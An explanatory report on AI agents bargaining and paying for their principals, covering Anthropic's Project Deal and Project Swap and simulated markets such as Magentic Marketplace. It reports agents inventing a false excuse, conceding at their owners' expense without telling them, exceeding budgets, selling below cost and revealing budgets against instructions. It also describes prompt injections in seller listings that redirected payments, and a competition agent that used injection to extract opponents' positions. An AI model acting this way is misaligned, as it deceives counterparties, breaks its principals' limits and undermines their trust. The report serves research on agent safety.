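# AI agents negotiating and paying each other at machine speed

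## What slows a deal, and what changes when software acts for both sides

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that takes actions for a person or an organisation. It may search a shop's catalogue, make an offer, accept terms or send a payment. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A deal is an agent-to-agent transaction when software acts for both sides at the moment of agreement or payment, even if people chose the goods or set the limits beforehand.

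The words "principal" and "agent" come from the law of agency, which limits an agent to the authority that the principal gave. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies the same limit to software, so an agent running an errand for its user oversteps its authority if it also gathers training data for the company behind its model. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls the agent's authority "derivative", meaning that an agent working inside someone's shopping account has the account holder's permission and no separate right to be there. Working inside the account distinguishes the agent from earlier tools. A search engine stays outside and returns links, and a browser extension may change how a page looks but normally leaves the user to carry out each transaction.

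Definitions of "AI agent" vary. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, counts any software that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions as an agent. Its definition in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes some recommender systems that contain no language model. "Agentic AI" usually means something larger than one agent. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term for systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods.

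### The stages of a deal

Economists call the costs of an exchange beyond its price "transaction costs". The encyclopedia entry *Transaction Cost* gives examples of three kinds: finding opportunities to trade, reaching an agreement, and making sure both sides honour it. It also repeats the economist Oliver Williamson's comparison of these costs to friction in a machine. A business purchase breaks down further, into about seven stages.

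| Stage | Who traditionally acts | What takes the time | What someone may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | A shopper, or a firm's purchasing staff | Comparing sellers and checking that they can supply | A seller with no track record |
| Bargaining | Buyer and seller, or their negotiators | Each offer waits for an answer | A term that one side has misread |
| Internal approval | Managers, finance staff, lawyers | Several people read the same document in turn | Spending over budget |
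| Signing | Someone with authority to bind the firm | The document waits for that person | A wrong name, amount or date |
| Payment | The payer, banks, card companies | Fraud checks, then settlement, the actual transfer of money that completes a payment | A duplicate invoice |
| Delivery | The seller, a carrier, whoever receives the goods | Packing and transport | Missing or damaged goods |
| Dispute | Buyer and seller, then a card company or a court | Gathering evidence and hearing both sides | An error that got past everyone earlier |

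Small purchases skip most of these steps. At a supermarket till, nobody bargains or signs a contract, and payment and delivery happen together. In business, the steps can also come in a different order, since many firms pay only after the goods arrive. The parties don't always need to sign a contract either, because a purchase order is often just an offer that becomes a contract once the seller accepts it.

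For firms, much of the delay comes from gathering input internally and waiting for the other side to respond. The University of Iowa's *Contract Metrics*, a page about research contracts, says that complex contracts may need input from several campus offices, and that the university has almost no control over how quickly the sponsor answers its proposed changes. Large companies have the same internal problem. World Commerce & Contracting's *Can the contracting process improve without an owner* (2021), written with the accounting firm KPMG, reports that an average contract passes through at least seven departments or functions with competing goals.

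SpotDraft's *Contract Cycle Time Benchmarks* lists a procurement contract as taking about 21 days for the fastest teams, 33 for a median team and 60 to 90 or more for the slowest. The median for non-disclosure and intellectual-property agreements is about 18 days. A non-disclosure agreement is often only a few pages long, so most of those 18 days are presumably spent waiting. SpotDraft, which sells contract software, compiled these ranges from other organisations' research and advises readers to use them only as a rough guide.

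Any such figure depends on which steps are timed. APQC's *Average cycle time in days to establish a contract with a supplier*, a standard measure from a benchmarking organisation, runs from the start of negotiations to the signature. It leaves out the search for a supplier, payment, delivery and any dispute. A software company that advertises a two-minute deal may have timed only the bargaining, in which case comparing it with a 33-day contract would be meaningless.

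### Waiting and checking

Some delays slow a deal without making it safer, such as when a contract sits in an inbox from Friday to Monday. Others give someone the chance to catch a mistake. For example, a clerk who compares an invoice with the order may see that the supplier has billed for 1,000 boxes instead of 100.

A delay that catches errors can look the same from outside as one that only wastes time, and the same step can do either. A manager who approves every request unread adds a day and checks nothing. A buyer waiting overnight for a quotation may remember that the office is moving next month and doesn't need the furniture. Williamson's comparison with friction therefore fits only part of the delay. Time works as a check only if someone can see the error and has the power to refuse before the deal goes further.

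A program can do this check instead of a person. It can compare each payment with a budget and refuse one in milliseconds, but it catches only the errors that its rules describe. With a $3,000 budget for desks, it would reject a $5,000 order but approve a $2,900 order for desks that nobody wants.

Shopping agents complicate this because they can run several stages together, which the DRCF calls the "bundling" of actions. In its example, an agent pulls personal data from several sources, compares products, accepts terms, starts the payment and passes data to third parties for delivery, all almost simultaneously and without presenting any of these to the user as a separate decision. The regulators ask whether consumers will understand what they have handed over, and when the agent will involve them again.

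### From fixed orders to free text

Computers have ordered goods from one another for decades. Under electronic data interchange (EDI), one firm's computer sends another a purchase order or invoice in a standard format, which the other processes without anyone retyping it. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) traces the later steps in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can adopt. These steps began with people ordering through websites with automated systems behind them, and later included connected devices that place their own orders, shopping bots that work through websites, trading algorithms and chatbots that negotiate.

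The older systems follow fixed rules. Suppose a stock program orders 500 boxes from the same supplier whenever fewer than 200 remain. The supplier replies that the usual box is out of stock, but a slightly larger one is available at 5 per cent off until Friday. The program has no rule for this, so a person has to take over. An AI agent can read the reply, ask whether the larger box fits the same pallet, and propose 8 per cent off for an order of 700. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, makes a similar distinction between traditional automation, which carries out predefined processes, today's chatbots, which mainly produce answers, and agents, which may judge from context when to act and when to ask for confirmation.

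UNCITRAL noted that businesses had used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk purchases and for dealings under a framework agreed in advance, such as the rules of an online platform. Such a framework can settle who is responsible for a message that a computer sends and who bears the loss if the message is wrong. UNCITRAL's delegates expected AI to extend automation to more complicated terms and to parties with no prior framework between them.

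Composing its own replies also makes the software harder to predict. An engineer can list everything the stock program might do, but nobody can do that for a system that may answer the same message differently on different days. In March 2026 the CMA described most business deployments as bounded, with limited authority in dealings with consumers and frequent hand-offs to staff.

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, such as in a product description, to change what the agent does. The DRCF expects agents to increase this risk because they take in untrusted material from many sources, including the open internet, and act on it.

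### Who or what is on the other side

When an agent negotiates with a person, it has to wait for replies, so the person's working hours set the pace however fast the agent is. The person can also notice that an offer makes no sense and ask about it. Walmart's automated negotiations with its suppliers are an example of this arrangement.

The agent may instead face a fixed website designed for people. The price is usually not negotiable, so the agent has to find the item, fill in the form and complete the checkout, which can be the hard part. Angie Jones, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), describes a friend whose agent could not restock the groceries without her help, because shops have spent years designing their sites to block bots. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks visitors to prove they are human, cannot distinguish an authorised shopping agent from a program intended to commit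 fraud.

In a third arrangement, the agent deals with an ordinary program through a connection designed for machines. The agent sends a structured request for a product or a piece of data, and the program follows fixed rules to reply with a price or a refusal. The agent has no pages to click through and usually doesn't haggle. x402, a method of paying inside a web request, was designed for this sort of purchase.

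Finally, an agent may face another agent. Each can make proposals, give reasons and do things the other doesn't expect, and each can misread the other. Neither has to wait for a person unless its principal or the surrounding system requires it. AAIF gives the example of agents that buy small digital services from other agents during a larger task. The person who assigned the task may never see a checkout screen.

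The definition of an agent-to-agent transaction covers more than this last arrangement. If a website's order system automatically accepts an agent's purchase, software has acted for both sides at the moment of agreement, even though only one of the two programs can generate language. Two conventional trading programs can also make a deal without any language model, as in the court case *Quoine v B2C2*.

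### Refusing, stopping and undoing a purchase

A checkpoint is any step at which a person, a rule or an institution can refuse, stop or undo a transaction. All three kinds appear in an example from the specification of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed. A shopper wants to buy a certain pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, but does not plan to be present when that happens.

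To get permission in advance under AP2, the agent first repeats back what it understands the shopper to want. The shopper confirms it, proves their identity with a fingerprint or something similar, and signs the conditions. Advance permission can only cover what the shopper thought of. A $100 limit doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong width, choosing a seller with a bad reputation or accepting a charge for returns.

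Firms also give permission in advance, through budgets and rules about how much each person may approve. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent against the same organisational record that governs human staff, and reserving part of the spending limit before each purchase. The reservation matters when agents act quickly, because two agents sharing a $10,000 limit could otherwise each see $10,000 available and spend $20,000 between them.

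A live stop acts while the deal is under way. If the price falls to $95 at three in the morning and the shop is unsure which version of the shoe the shopper meant, AP2 lets it call the shopper back to confirm. The bank that issued the card can also challenge a payment and ask for approval in its app. A spending cap is a live stop too, if something other than the agent enforces it. A card that refuses anything above $100 enforces the limit even when the agent fails to follow its instructions. People can limit live stops to cases where the stakes justify the interruption, which is why DRCF wants clear thresholds for when an agent must ask.

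A deal can be reversed after it is done. If the shoes arrive in the wrong size, the shopper can ask for a refund, dispute the charge with the card company or, for a larger sum, go to court. Reversal requires someone with the power to order it, money that can still be recovered, and evidence. The signed record of what the shopper approved is proof of what happened and can help settle who pays. But as AAIF notes, such a record is "not a live checkpoint", so it can't stop a deal in progress.

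Ordinary online payment protections assume that a person is looking at a trusted screen when the money moves, an assumption AP2 is designed to replace. Without that person, the checkpoints could disappear, so that the deal is complete before anyone can refuse it and nobody can undo it later. They could move, so that a shopper who once reviewed the basket now signs a limit a week earlier or relies on a refund a week later. They could also stay where they were, so that two agents settle a price in seconds but the contract waits as long as ever for a signature. The outcome may differ between a small experiment such as Project Deal, a card payment and the stock-market crash of May 2010. It depends on which steps were timed, which of them a person used to perform, and who could still refuse, details that announcements of fast deals tend to omit.

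## Project Deal: 69 people let agents trade their belongings

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a week-long second-hand market for its staff in which AI agents did all the buying and selling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published the following April, compares the market to Craigslist, the American classified ads site. Sixty-nine employees in the San Francisco office took part, and their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

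Earlier research on bargaining between agents had mostly used imaginary goods or synthetic databases. Project Deal used belongings people wanted to get rid of, and the buyers had to accept what their agents chose.

### From the interview to the handover

Each participant first talked to Claude for less than ten minutes. Claude asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person's answers went into a system prompt for their own agent, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work.

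The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software picked them in random order, and on its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer for someone else's, or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language with no set format for offers. The agents never asked their owners for advice during the haggling or for approval of the final price.

The agents had therefore taken over finding a partner, bargaining, approving the deal and the equivalent of signing it. People still handled payment and delivery. Participants filled in a survey and found out which deals counted. Anthropic then gave each of them a gift card worth their $100 budget plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent. The snowboard changed hands only when its seller brought it to the party where everyone swapped their goods, however quickly the two agents had agreed on the deal.

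Anthropic's account doesn't report how long individual deals took. Project Deal is good evidence that agents can negotiate agreements without help, but it offers little evidence about how fast they can do so, because the random rota decided when each agent could reply.

### Four markets at once

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods only for deals made in Run A. They could follow Runs A and B on Slack, but did not know which run was real or how the runs differed.

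The mixed runs tested whether a better model gets its user a better deal. Comparing Opus users with Haiku users could mislead, because one group might own nicer things. Random assignment reduces that problem, and Anthropic also compared each person's results across runs. Someone with Haiku in Run B and Opus in Run C had the same goods, price limits and instructions in both, so any difference in results must come from the model or from luck. Running each kind of market twice gave more data for separating the two.

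Every agent in the real market ran on Opus, so nobody lost actual money by having the weaker agent. The Haiku losses in the results all come from a market in which no goods changed hands.

### What the stronger model was worth

The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

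| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.63 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.217 points higher | 0.378 |

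Two extra deals is a large gap, given that the average participant in the real run took part in only about five, counting both sales and purchases. But giving everyone Opus might not produce two more deals each, because an Opus agent in a mixed market may get a deal by beating a Haiku agent that was trying to buy the same item.

Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so price differences that look small in dollars can be large relative to the price. It is fairer to compare the average difference with the mean price of $20.05, because a few expensive goods raise both. The stronger model's advantage was about 12 or 13 per cent of that mean. This gain came at the other participant's expense, so when an Opus buyer saved money, the seller received that much less. Anthropic cautions that the estimate covers only completed deals and may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding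 good opportunities.

The most striking example is the sale of a broken folding bike. In an all-Opus run, the agent for an employee called Rowan advertised for any kind of bike and said it could spend up to $100. The agent for a colleague, Celine, suggested about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repair. Rowan's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55, Celine's proposed $65, and they agreed. When Haiku was Celine's agent, it sold the same bike to Rowan for $38. The $27 gap shows how badly one deal can go, but it is about ten times the average advantage for a seller using Opus, so it isn't typical of what a Haiku user should expect.

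Some of the advantage may come from the asking price, before any haggling starts. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

Rowan could also have done worse in the bike sale. His agent announced its limit in its first message, and a tougher seller could have opened at $100. An agent needs to know its principal's ceiling to decide when to accept, counter or walk away, but telling the other side may change how that side bargains. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which takes Project Deal as its starting point, uses simulated bargaining and auctions to study this problem.

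When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the one Anthropic found when it compared buyers of the same item. Some of the larger gap may reflect which goods were sold, so the smaller estimate is safer.

### Whether anyone noticed

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the balanced midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also showed people what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

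Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents in a real market might not realise they are worse off, an implication it calls uncomfortable. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Twenty-eight people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. The fairness average can also hide unfair deals, because it would be 4 if half the deals were unfair to the buyer and the other half were unfair to the seller.

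There's also a more innocent explanation for the 11. People ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, and someone who got a book they had wanted for years may not care that it cost $3 more. That person lost a little money to a better agent but isn't worse off by their own standards.

Still, noticing would be harder outside the experiment, because these participants could compare four sets of results and an ordinary user gets only one. A seller whose broken bike goes for $38 can't know that another model would have got $65, and $38 is a believable price for a broken bike. Requiring her approval would help only if she already had a higher price in mind, and then she could have set it as a minimum beforehand.

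### Telling an agent to bargain hard

If a weaker model costs its user money, the user might hope to make up for it with better instructions. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, including one who told his to start with very low offers. Another wanted his agent to be nice because the people on the other side were his coworkers.

Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant.

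The agents did follow their instructions, but an instruction can change how an agent talks without changing the price it settles for. Rowan asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character throughout, even pretending to wipe away tears over the folding bike.

This finding is weaker than the one about models. Participants got Haiku at random but chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may differ from the rest in other ways, as their asking prices suggest. Anthropic acknowledges that the result does not fit well with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents do.

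### Buying without asking the owner

One participant learned at the party that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste well from a short interview, but the interview had evidently not covered what he already had. He would have caught the mistake if the agent had asked him to confirm the purchase.

Another agent offered a free day with its owner's dog. During the long discussion that followed, one of the two agents invented a story about a chair and falsely said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online, and treats the episode as a warning about using such a system without more safeguards. The invention did no harm here, and the day with the dog went ahead. But if an agent selling a second-hand bike falsely said it had new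 brakes, its owner would have to deal with an angry buyer.

In the real run, people could read the messages as the agents wrote them. An owner might have spotted either problem in time, but had no way to step in. Owners had control only beforehand, through the interview, the price limits and the budget. Anthropic describes no procedure for cancelling a deal or returning the goods, although colleagues who meet in person could presumably resolve a problem like the duplicate snowboard themselves.

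Restoring the sign-off would have taken little effort at this scale, since asking both owners before each of the 186 deals comes to about five questions per person over a week. It would have caused some delay, during which another agent might have taken the item. Anthropic left the step out to see what agents would do alone, and noted in a footnote that the arrangement "doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world".

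Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which mentions Project Deal as an early step in this research, argues that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. It may not be when agents make thousands of deals. The company's researchers expect some of these institutions to combine people and agents, and others to replace people entirely because agents are faster or cheaper.

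### Colleagues as customers

Project Deal was a very friendly market. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company whose product they were testing, and they traded with money their employer had given them. A seller who lied about a bike would have seen the buyer again at work. In the survey, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service, but they were stating an interest rather than buying anything, and they had already liked the idea enough to volunteer.

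Businesses would have stronger reasons to exploit a weakness. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and expects that sellers elsewhere might design their listings to catch agents' attention or use prompt injection against them. Researchers have so far looked for these problems mainly in simulations. *BazaarBench* (2026), for example, has 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days and records six types of safety failure.

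The dollar figures are also specific to two models that Anthropic has since superseded. Newer models may haggle better, but that won't by itself close any gap between people who can afford a stronger model and people who can't.

### The book swap of 2026

No outside group appears to have repeated Project Deal with real people and real goods. Anthropic ran a sequel, a book exchange among employees in six offices. Each person brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better (Anthropic, *Project Swap*, 2026).

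The researchers also had each participant rank ten books, which let them check how well an agent understood the person it represented. For each of the 45 possible pairs, they compared which book the agent and the person preferred. The two agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

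According to Anthropic, the market's shortcomings came mostly from what the agents didn't know about the people they represented, and less from how they traded. The duplicate snowboard is consistent with this. A more skilful negotiator would not fix the problem, because an agent can get a good price on a book its owner doesn't want.

The researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. This is better evidence than Project Deal's, because this time the researchers set the instructions themselves. The instructions did have some effect. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, says that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better for their owners. An effect that small could easily have gone undetected among Project Deal's 69 participants.

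Some of the more cooperative agents were generous at their owners' expense. They knowingly accepted books that their owners had ranked lower, so that every agent could get one. A person swapping books with colleagues might well approve, but someone whose agent is negotiating a salary probably would not, and would have no reason to suspect a concession unless the agent reported it.

Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while still reaching a fair result, according to unnamed people cited by the Financial Times and reported by 凤凰网. The company declined to comment. According to the same report, Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious the agent should be of the other side's agent. The company has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules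 it must follow. Such a document would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard only if the owner had mentioned the first one.

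## Simulated markets: what agents do when speed and persuasion count

Project Deal chose at random which agent went next, so replying faster didn't help anyone make a sale, and the sellers were colleagues with little reason to manipulate anyone. In a simulated market, researchers can make speed matter and give sellers a reason to manipulate buyers. The goods and money are imaginary, so a bad purchase hurts nobody. Microsoft Research built such a market for *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) and released it as open-source software.

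### Ordering dinner through two agents

In this market, an assistant agent acts for each customer and a service agent for each business. One invented customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant searches for restaurants, gets back names and short descriptions, and writes to the ones it chooses. The restaurants' agents can answer in ordinary text or send an order proposal, a structured offer that lists dishes and prices. The assistant accepts a proposal by paying for it.

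Nobody asks Alice before the payment, and the agents cannot cancel it afterwards. The researchers generated markets with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and larger ones with 100 customers and 300 businesses. They also made a second version in which customers hire contractors.

The researchers scored each purchase by what the customer gained from it:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, Alice's dinner is worth $22 to her, and buying it for $10 at a suitable restaurant leaves her $12 better off. The same dish for $8 at a restaurant without live music scores minus $8, which is harsh because a real diner would still get a meal for the money. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all purchases, so it doesn't include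 how the businesses fared.

The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several smaller models that anyone can download. With an ordinary keyword search, the proprietary models produced more welfare than a rule that always picked the cheapest restaurant serving the right dishes. Asking questions helped because the price list leaves out details such as live music. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total welfare.

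### The first proposal usually wins

When several businesses sent proposals, assistants accepted the first to arrive between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time.

*Magentic Marketplace* describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. That range fits most of the results, but when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. The ratio measures only how often assistants chose each proposal. The money a customer loses by taking the first offer depends on how much the offers differ, and is zero if they are equally good.

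Suppose Alice's assistant receives offers of $12, $10 and $9, in that order and one second apart, from restaurants that meet her requirements. All three are acceptable because the dinner is worth $22 to her. If the assistant takes the first offer, she is $10 better off, which is $3 less than the $13 she would gain if it waited two seconds for the third.

Waiting for more offers gets a lower price on average, even though the cheapest offer won't always come last. If each restaurant's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $14, the expected lowest price among *n* offers is 8 + 6/(*n* + 1) dollars.

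| Offers compared | Expected lowest price | Saving over taking the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.00 | none |
| 2 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $9.50 | $1.50 |
| 5 | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 10 | $8.55 | $2.45 |

The second offer saves a dollar, while the last five together save only 45 cents. A short wait therefore gets most of the savings if the earlier offers stay open. A seller could punish waiting by making its offer expire after one second.

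The restaurants' incentives change too. A restaurant that cuts its price from $12 to $9 gains nothing if its agent replies third, so it would do better to spend the money on a faster system. The researchers warn of an arms race in response times that would not improve the food.

### More search results, worse purchases

In the larger restaurant market, consumer welfare fell when the search returned 100 results instead of three, even though an agent can write to dozens of restaurants at once. It fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do only minimal reasoning, so the model may be capable of a better result.

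Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but got no better results. The researchers suspect that the bias towards early proposals is partly responsible, because an assistant that contacts more unsuitable restaurants is more likely to receive its first proposal from one of them and pay that restaurant.

### Sellers who exaggerate or cheat

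To test persuasion, the researchers put invented awards, fake reviews or frightening claims about competitors in some businesses' descriptions. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, text that imitated instructions from the system.

Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation, and GPT-4.1 was nearly as robust. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the ordinary sales tricks but had some trouble with the stronger form of prompt injection. GPT-4o and two of the small models did far worse, and prompt injection often sent all their payments to the cheating business. The fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

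Resisting manipulation and comparing honest offers seem to be separate skills. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate, but it was also one of the quickest to accept the first offer it received.

### When the agent has a budget and ignores it

In *Magentic Marketplace*, many businesses compete for each order. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) instead studies one buyer's agent haggling with one seller's agent. The buyer has a budget, the product has a listed retail price, and the seller loses money if it sells below its wholesale cost. The researchers paired nine models in both roles and varied the budget, sometimes setting it below the seller's cost so that the right outcome was no deal.

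The baseline for the price gaps was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 received 9.5 per cent less than this baseline on average, and GPT-3.5, the worst seller, received 14 per cent less. Weaker buyers paid about 2 per cent more. The average payment in the baseline was about $1.42 million, so a few very expensive products probably dominate these figures. The percentages are differences in payment, although the researchers describe the sellers' loss as lost profit. The effect on profit would be larger. A shop that buys an item for $80 and sells it for $90 instead of $100 loses 10 per cent of its revenue and half of its profit.

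Some agents also broke their limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent, while the other seven models stayed below 5 per cent. Only buyers with tight budgets overspent. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to sell below cost in almost 18.5 per cent of cases where the buyer could not afford the item, and even o4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, occasionally did the same.

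Large budgets led several models to pay more than the listed price, usually after the seller's agent asked what the buyer could spend. The buyers had instructions not to reveal their budgets unless strictly necessary, but many did. A buyer with $1,000 to spend on a $700 camera might then accept a demand for $950. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided this.

Even when they did not overpay in this way, agents bargained less when they had more money. They tended to accept an offer as soon as it fell below the budget, and the average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between budget levels. A buyer who sets a generous spending cap to avoid interruptions may therefore pay more for everything the agent buys, even though the cap is meant to protect them.

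In other negotiations, buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the rounds ran out without a deal. The researchers deliberately did little to improve the prompts, so these failures show how the models behave with plain instructions. A company that wrote its prompts more carefully might see fewer of them.

### Which instructions win a negotiation

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition to test how much the instructions matter. An early version of the paper reports 253 participants from more than 50 countries and about 120,000 negotiations. The competition later grew to 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers, according to Liang and Xu (2026) in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

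All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the participants could win only by writing better instructions. Their agents bargained over a chair, a tenancy and a job. The chair negotiation was about price alone, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In the other two, both sides could gain by conceding on issues they cared less about.

Agents with warm instructions, which told them to be friendly and show empathy, reached agreement more often. In the tenancy and job negotiations they also earned more points overall, because they were less likely to leave with nothing. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, the warm agents got less for themselves and the dominant ones got more. Participants chose the styles themselves, however, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways.

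The agent that took the most value for itself used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pushed back on any offer worse than those positions. Its author reported working for a company that provides AI negotiation to large corporations. The organisers also scored how the other side felt, and opposing agents rated the experience among the worst 4 per cent in the competition, which hurt the agent's overall ranking.

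The agent with the best combined results followed instructions to work through its priorities, its price limits and the other side's likely aims before negotiating, and to keep those notes hidden from its opponent. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked near the top both for what it gained and for how satisfied its opponents were.

Participants in Project Deal got little from telling their agents to bargain hard. The competition suggests that a prompt can still make a large difference when its author has days to test it, though few people selling an old bike will spend that long.

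### What newer models get right

Loss-making deals have become much rarer, at least among the strongest models. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer and a seller agreed on the quantity and payment for a supply contract. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, the middle group in 0.6 per cent and the flagship models in none.

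Agents rarely agreed to trade at a loss, but it still happened. In one negotiation from *Who Should Know What?*, a buyer running on Claude Sonnet 5 agreed to pay 55 for something worth 41.4 to it, even though it had already written in its reasoning that the difference was negative. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the trade.

Newer agents are also less likely to settle for the other side's opening price. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 models run a simulated online business and scores them on how much of each bargaining range they keep when buying from suppliers. Accepting the supplier's first quote would score 0.50. The weakest bargainer, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.596 and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.811.

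In Liang and Xu's experiment, the models that bargained better also took more rounds. The flagship models averaged 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9 per cent of the possible joint gain, while the weakest averaged 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0 per cent. Game theory predicts that fully rational bargainers would take only 1.25 rounds, because the experiment penalises both sides for delay. Under that penalty, the extra rounds took away between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gain. Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test, and agents that reply in seconds would usually lose very little by taking another round.

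The evidence on whether models favour options listed first is mixed. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and presented every choice in both orders. The five models that picked the first-listed hotel at least 88 per cent of the time were all small or weak. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a seller can charge by adding a marketing cue, found a strong bias towards the first options listed. The two tests present products differently, so a model that compares two hotels without this bias may still show it when products are presented another way.

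Neither study tests the order in which offers arrive, and nobody appears to have repeated that part of the Microsoft experiment with 2026 models. In 2025, the stronger models treated the three positions in a search list almost equally but still accepted the first proposal. A good result on hotel lists is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped favoring early proposals.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that leading models selling to several possible buyers fixate on the bids they already have instead of checking what other buyers would pay. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first price posted influenced both buyers and sellers. The opposing side's opening offers clustered around that price, even though that side had no need to follow it.

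Deadlines can also bring back errors. *BazaarBench*, the simulated second-hand market, compared ordinary trading with trading under time pressure. Under pressure, deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, but the share of purchases linked to a failure by the seller also rose, from 14 to 19 per cent. Of the 170 such purchases under time pressure, 161 involved an item that the seller had also promised to somebody else. The share did not rise in the market whose background agents ran on GPT-5.5.

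In Kireyev's test, more capable models chose hotels more consistently, but some preferred cheaper rooms and others better-reviewed ones. The average booking cost $247 a night with GPT-5.4 and $393 with Phi-4 Mini, from the same sets of hotels. If a traveller never stated a preference, the booking would reflect the model's.

Liang and Xu also found that the more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. Alibaba's flagship was the weakest seller against other companies' flagships, keeping 27 per cent of the gain. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so it could not have shown a difference between companies' models.

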